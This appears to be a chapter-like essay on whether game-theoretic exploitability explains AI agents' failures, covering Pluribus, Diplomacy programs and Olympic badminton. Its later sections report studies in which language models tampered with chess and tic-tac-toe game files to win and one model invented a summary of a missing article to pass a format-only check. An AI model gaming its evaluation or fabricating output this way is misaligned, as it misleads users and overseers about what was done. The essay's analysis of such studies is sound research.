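With more than two players, an agent can lose while playing an exact equilibrium strategy, as Facebook AI (2019) notes in its announcement of Pluribus, the program it developed with Carnegie Mellon. In the Lemonade Stand Game, for example, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Spacing the players evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it. If the ring is a clock face and there are three players, they should be four hours apart. But one player may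 compute an equilibrium that puts it at twelve o'clock, while another computes a different equilibrium and goes to one o'clock. Both are then badly placed, even though each has followed an equilibrium strategy.

Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals, rather than one that plays an equilibrium. They trained the program, Pluribus, by self-play with a form of regret minimisation, although this method isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in such a game. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25. In another 10,000 hands, two professionals separately played against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won 32 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 15. The announcement also includes a third professional's results in this second format, which lower the copies'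 average to 23 mbb/hand.

In the second format, five copies of Pluribus could have cooperated against one person, which would have been unfair in the way the coin game is. Brown and Sandholm rule out deliberate collusion because Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents or know who they are. The professionals in the first format also had little chance to form an alliance, because they played under aliases and did not know who else was taking part. The results are good evidence that Pluribus beats strong players who each play for themselves, but they do not show how it would do against five people who had agreed on a plan.

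Poker may also be a weak test of what changes with more players. Facebook AI notes that poker players have limited opportunity to communicate and collude, and that self-play algorithms fail in some very simple coordination games. Dewey and colleagues observe that in hold'em most players fold after the opening round of betting, so a large share of hands soon have only two players left. Whatever one of them wins from the pot, the other does not, so the rest of the hand is close to the situation the ability account describes. In Liar's Poker everyone stays in until the end, but the evidence is weaker. Solly gained an average of 0.17 units a round over 100 three-player hands against pairs of elite players, with a standard error of 0.15, which is consistent with no advantage.

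### When self-play keeps its guarantee

MacQueen and Wright looked for a property of multiplayer games that would explain results like Pluribus's. They define a strategy's vulnerability as the difference between what it earns with its training partners and the least it could earn with new opponents. They prove that self-play by regret minimisation produces a strategy with low vulnerability if the game meets two conditions.

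The first condition is that the game nearly splits into separate two-player games, one for each pair of players, each with payoffs that add up to a constant. A player's total payoff is then close to the sum of what it earns in its two-player games. The second condition is that an equilibrium of the whole game is nearly an equilibrium in each of the two-player games.

A game called Offense-Defense shows why splitting is not enough. Players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can either defend or relax. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, player 0 can safely relax, and nobody gains by changing alone, because whoever turned on player 0 would be open to attack from the other. But player 0 is safe only because the other two are attacking each other. If both attack player 0 instead, player 0 loses to each of them.

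If δ is the largest error in any payoff when the game is split, and γ is the most a player could gain by switching in any of the two-player games, then with n players

vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

The coin game fails the splitting condition. If the payoff for picking heads were the sum of two parts, each depending on a different opponent, the payoffs when both opponents pick heads and when both pick tails would add up to the same total as the payoffs in the two cases where they differ. The totals are actually 0 − 2 = −2 and 1 + 1 = 2. The gap of 4 is spread over four payoffs, so at least one of them is wrong by 1 or more. The bound is therefore at least 2, which is the most anyone can lose in a round.

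The results are much better for poker. In a three-player version of Leduc hold'em, MacQueen and Wright trained strategies by self-play from many random starting points and measured how nearly the game splits when players use those strategies. δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a vulnerability bound of 0.026. The bounds were about two and a half times the vulnerability they measured by playing the strategies against one another. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that multiplayer Texas hold'em is similar, at least in the parts of the game that good players reach, but the full game is too large to check.

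This guarantee is narrower than the one for two players. The Leduc figures cover opponents who trained in the same way, and the theory assumes that opponents cannot coordinate their random choices, so it excludes the pair with the shared coin. MacQueen and Wright repeated the experiment on a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. There δ and γ were much higher, and strategies from self-play did badly with new partners.

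### Partners who fail to match

The matching game described earlier is the simplest example of this problem. An agent that has learned always to choose a scores the maximum of 1 with its own copy, as does an agent that has learned always to choose b, but the two score 0 together.

Exploitability can still be computed by using the most a player can guarantee as the value. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of 1/2 and always choosing *a* guarantees 0, so their exploitabilities are 0 and 1/2. But a partner can hold a player who always chooses *a* to 0 only by refusing to match, which lowers the partner's own payoff just as much. Exploitability ranks a player who matches half the time above one who could match every time with a cooperative partner, because it measures protection against an adversary and this game has none.

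Both agents want to match, so neither has the wrong goal. Knowing each other's habit would not necessarily help, because if both then switch, the first chooses b, the second chooses a, and they still score 0. One must switch while the other stays put, and they need an agreement between them because no fact about either agent alone determines which should switch.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that equilibrium can be a poor standard even when the players coordinate on one. They construct games in which both players earn more by following maximin, which means choosing the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, than they would in any equilibrium. This remains true when the payoffs change slightly, so the result does not depend on exact values. A player who departs from equilibrium in such a game may not be making a mistake.

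### Self-play programs among people

The seven players in Diplomacy compete but also need partners. They fight for control of a map of Europe, and their shares of the final score always add up to 100 per cent. But a unit often cannot take a province without another unit's support, and the order to support must exactly match the order to move. In the "no-press" form players cannot talk, so they have to infer from one another's moves whom to help and how.

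Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained the program DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged a score of 78 per cent against top human players after a correction for luck, but an exploiter won about 90 per cent of its games against DORA. That weakness fits the ability account well, because the two-player version has a definite value and DORA fell short of it.

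The seven-player results are harder to explain by exploitability. One copy of a program played against six copies of another, so the single copy would earn one seventh of the score, or 14.3 per cent, if both programs played equally well. SearchBot, one of the opponents, had learned from human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
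| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

The most informative rows are the last two, which compare two runs of the same method that differed only in their random starting points. A single copy of each run did badly among copies of the other. If one run had simply learned to play better, its single copy should have done well. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that different runs may settle into different equilibria, each of which works only if everyone else follows it. For example, an agent can expect one unit to attack and its neighbour to support, while the players around it expect the reverse.

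In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that self-play alone cannot guarantee good results with people in such games, even with infinite computation and memory. Many conventions for cooperating are possible, and people use only a few of them. Their new program, Diplodocus, also trained by self-play, but its planning used the payoff

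expected score − λ × (distance from human play),

where the distance compares a strategy's move probabilities with those of a network that imitates people, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Both programs then played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, with one program and six people in each game. The better version of Diplodocus averaged 27 per cent and ranked first among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points, and ranked 32nd. It may have been about as good as the average participant, but its results in the two-player version were far better.

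A program that could solve a two-player zero-sum game would gain nothing in that game from a penalty for not playing like a human. In Diplomacy, the penalty helped because it gave the program information about the other six players that the rules don't contain. Diplodocus used a range of penalties to model how people would play, but only a very small one to choose most of its own moves, so the penalty was more a way to predict the other players than a competing goal.

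In two-player zero-sum games, a player could in principle work out good play from the payoffs alone, and falling short meant failing to do so. DORA could have calculated perfectly and still not known what its partners expected. A defender can fairly call this ignorance of human conventions a capability failure, but doing so gives up the idea that agents fail because they haven't worked out good play from the payoffs.

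### Losing on purpose

At the 2012 London Olympics, officials disqualified four pairs in women's doubles badminton for trying to lose. Results in the group stage decided who would play whom in the knockout rounds. The pairs had already qualified for those rounds and stood to get an easier draw by losing their last group match, so they hit serves into the net and returns out of court.

Considered on its own, each badminton match was a zero-sum game in which a win was worth 1 and a loss −1. A pair that serves into the net every time loses to any pair that can keep the shuttlecock in play. If the pairs are equally good, the value of the match is 0, so the exploitability of this strategy is 1, the maximum. Someone who saw only the match and its payoffs would wrongly conclude that these players, some of the best in the world, could not serve.

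The draw is a much better explanation. Suppose a pair expects a 60 per cent chance of a medal if it loses the match and a 40 per cent chance if it wins. Losing is then the sensible choice, and a more skilful pair would only be better at losing on purpose. In both of the matches that led to the disqualifications, both pairs were trying to lose, so the winner of each match got the higher match payoff but not the result it wanted.

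A parent who lets a child win at chess loses for a reason outside chess. The badminton players, however, wanted medals in badminton, and the tournament was designed so that winning a match could make a medal less likely. One could test this explanation by assigning knockout opponents at random, regardless of the group results. If the draw was the reason, the same pairs should start trying to win.

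### Changing the game instead of winning it

A player may also act outside the game's moves. In a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, language models playing chess altered the game's environment instead of winning on the board. Researchers call this specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that developers or users did not intend but that scores highly according to an evaluation function.

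*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) tested the same tendency in tic-tac-toe. The prompt described a game in progress on a computer, including its files and the commands available. The game did not exist, and each model gave a single reply saying what it would do. The options included making a move, changing the files or leaving the session.

The model was playing X, and its position was already lost. O held the centre and both top corners, so it threatened to complete a diagonal in either bottom corner, and the model could block only one of them. X could not have beaten even a careless opponent, because its only open line was the empty bottom row, which would have taken three consecutive moves to fill.

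This position is therefore worth −1 to the model, and every legal move earns −1 against correct play. By the formula, every legal move has an exploitability of 0, so the measure cannot distinguish between legal moves here. It also does not cover the choice the experiment was about, which was whether to change the files. The table shows how often each model chose to do so under six different instructions.

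| Instruction to the model | o1 | r1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Do anything to win | 28% | 36% | 62% |
| Play as an "evil" agent that aims to win | 11% | 48% | 75% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 81% | 80% |
| Never consider a losing move | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the six instructions, the rates were 17.5 per cent for o1, 27.5 per cent for r1 and 37.1 per cent for o3-mini. Malmqvist takes the difference as a sign that models with stronger reasoning are more inclined to game a task. These averages depend heavily on which instructions the experiment included, and when simply told to win, the models almost always made a legal move. Listing the files and how to change them may also have given the models the idea of doing so. A model might behave differently in a real environment than in a description of one.

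The effect of the instructions is stronger evidence, because a difference in playing ability cannot explain it. r1 never changed the files under one instruction and changed them 81 per cent of the time under another, although the position and the model's knowledge of tic-tac-toe were the same in every row. A better explanation is that the models understood the instructions as asking for different things. It is less clear that they misunderstood. Someone who tells a player to find a creative way to win a hopeless game might mean that almost anything is allowed.

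Later work found similar behavior in tasks that are not games. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the chess and tic-tac-toe experiments as single toy settings, and they built eight settings that included customer service, sales and programming. In most of these, every leading model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often, though newer models have since replaced all of these.

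In four pairs of models, one model had received further training in reasoning by reinforcement learning and the other had not. The further training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. Part of this increase may reflect ability, since some of the models without the training struggled with the more complicated settings and never reached the point where they could game them. If ability contributes to gaming, making a model more capable is unlikely to stop it. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or letting it give up, lowered the rates but not to zero.

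Exploitability cannot predict what an agent will do outside the legal moves of its game, because it compares strategies that choose only among those moves and takes its payoffs from the results. This covers everything that Cepheus, the near-perfect program for limit hold'em, can do, since Cepheus is a table of probabilities for folding, calling and raising. A language model could follow the same table and also have access to the computer that deals the cards. Its exploitability would be just as low, but that figure would not indicate what the model would do with that access.

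### Enlarging the game

A defender of the account can reply that these examples define the game too narrowly. If a player can alter the board, the analysis should count that as a move. If a badminton match affects the draw, the analysis should treat the whole tournament as the game. Once the game includes everything the player can do and everything that follows from it, any remaining failure is again a shortfall of ability.

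Enlarging the game often helps. Someone who had modelled the whole Olympic tournament as a game in advance could have seen that a pair might benefit from losing a match. But a tournament has more than two pairs, and the two that meet in a group match can both benefit or both suffer from results elsewhere. The larger game is therefore not a two-player zero-sum game, and the guarantees the account relies on do not apply to it. The same problem arises when a language model plays chess and the enlarged game includes the user who set the task. The user and the model do not have opposite interests, and the opposing chess program is a third player.

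A defender of the account could restore the two-player form by treating everyone and everything else as one opponent trying to minimize the agent's payoff. The minimax theorem then applies to any finite game. But the agent would also be treating its partners as enemies, so in the matching game it would toss a coin every round instead of learning what its partner does.

Even if the form could be restored, someone would have to assign payoffs to the new outcomes, because the rules of tic-tac-toe give none for changing the files or walking away. The next table shows the exploitability of each choice from the lost position under three ways of assigning the missing payoffs. In all three, changing the files is assumed to always succeed, and the enlarged game remains zero-sum.

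| Payoffs in the enlarged game | Play a legal move | Alter the game | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final board decides, so altering it wins; leaving loses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Altering counts as a loss; leaving counts as a draw | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Altering costs 2; leaving counts as a loss | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The value of the game is 1 in the top row, where a model that declines to cheat is maximally exploitable, and −1 in the bottom row, where the same model plays perfectly. Each row describes a complete game, and the account applies to all of them, but the original rules give no reason to prefer any one over another.

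When told never to consider a losing move, the three models chose to leave the game in 51 to 66 per cent of cases. Malmqvist lists leaving among the strategies for gaming the task but does not count it in the rates of gaming. Both decisions are defensible, but they assign different payoffs to leaving.

The difficulty is greater outside games. In one setting built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The scoring code checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that code and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Judged by the payoffs in the code, the model played extremely well. We can call this a failure only if we know that the user wanted to be told the file was empty, and the code does not contain that information.

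The designers could keep correcting the payoffs until every outcome had the one they intended. No action could then be both unintended and highly scored, so specification gaming would disappear by definition. But the designers would have had to put everything they wanted into the payoffs before anyone calculated exploitability. And a model trained on those payoffs might still learn to pursue something that was only correlated with them in training. If a defender of the account instead sets the payoffs according to whatever the model pursues, a made-up summary of a missing file may count as a success, even though the user still doesn't know the file was missing.
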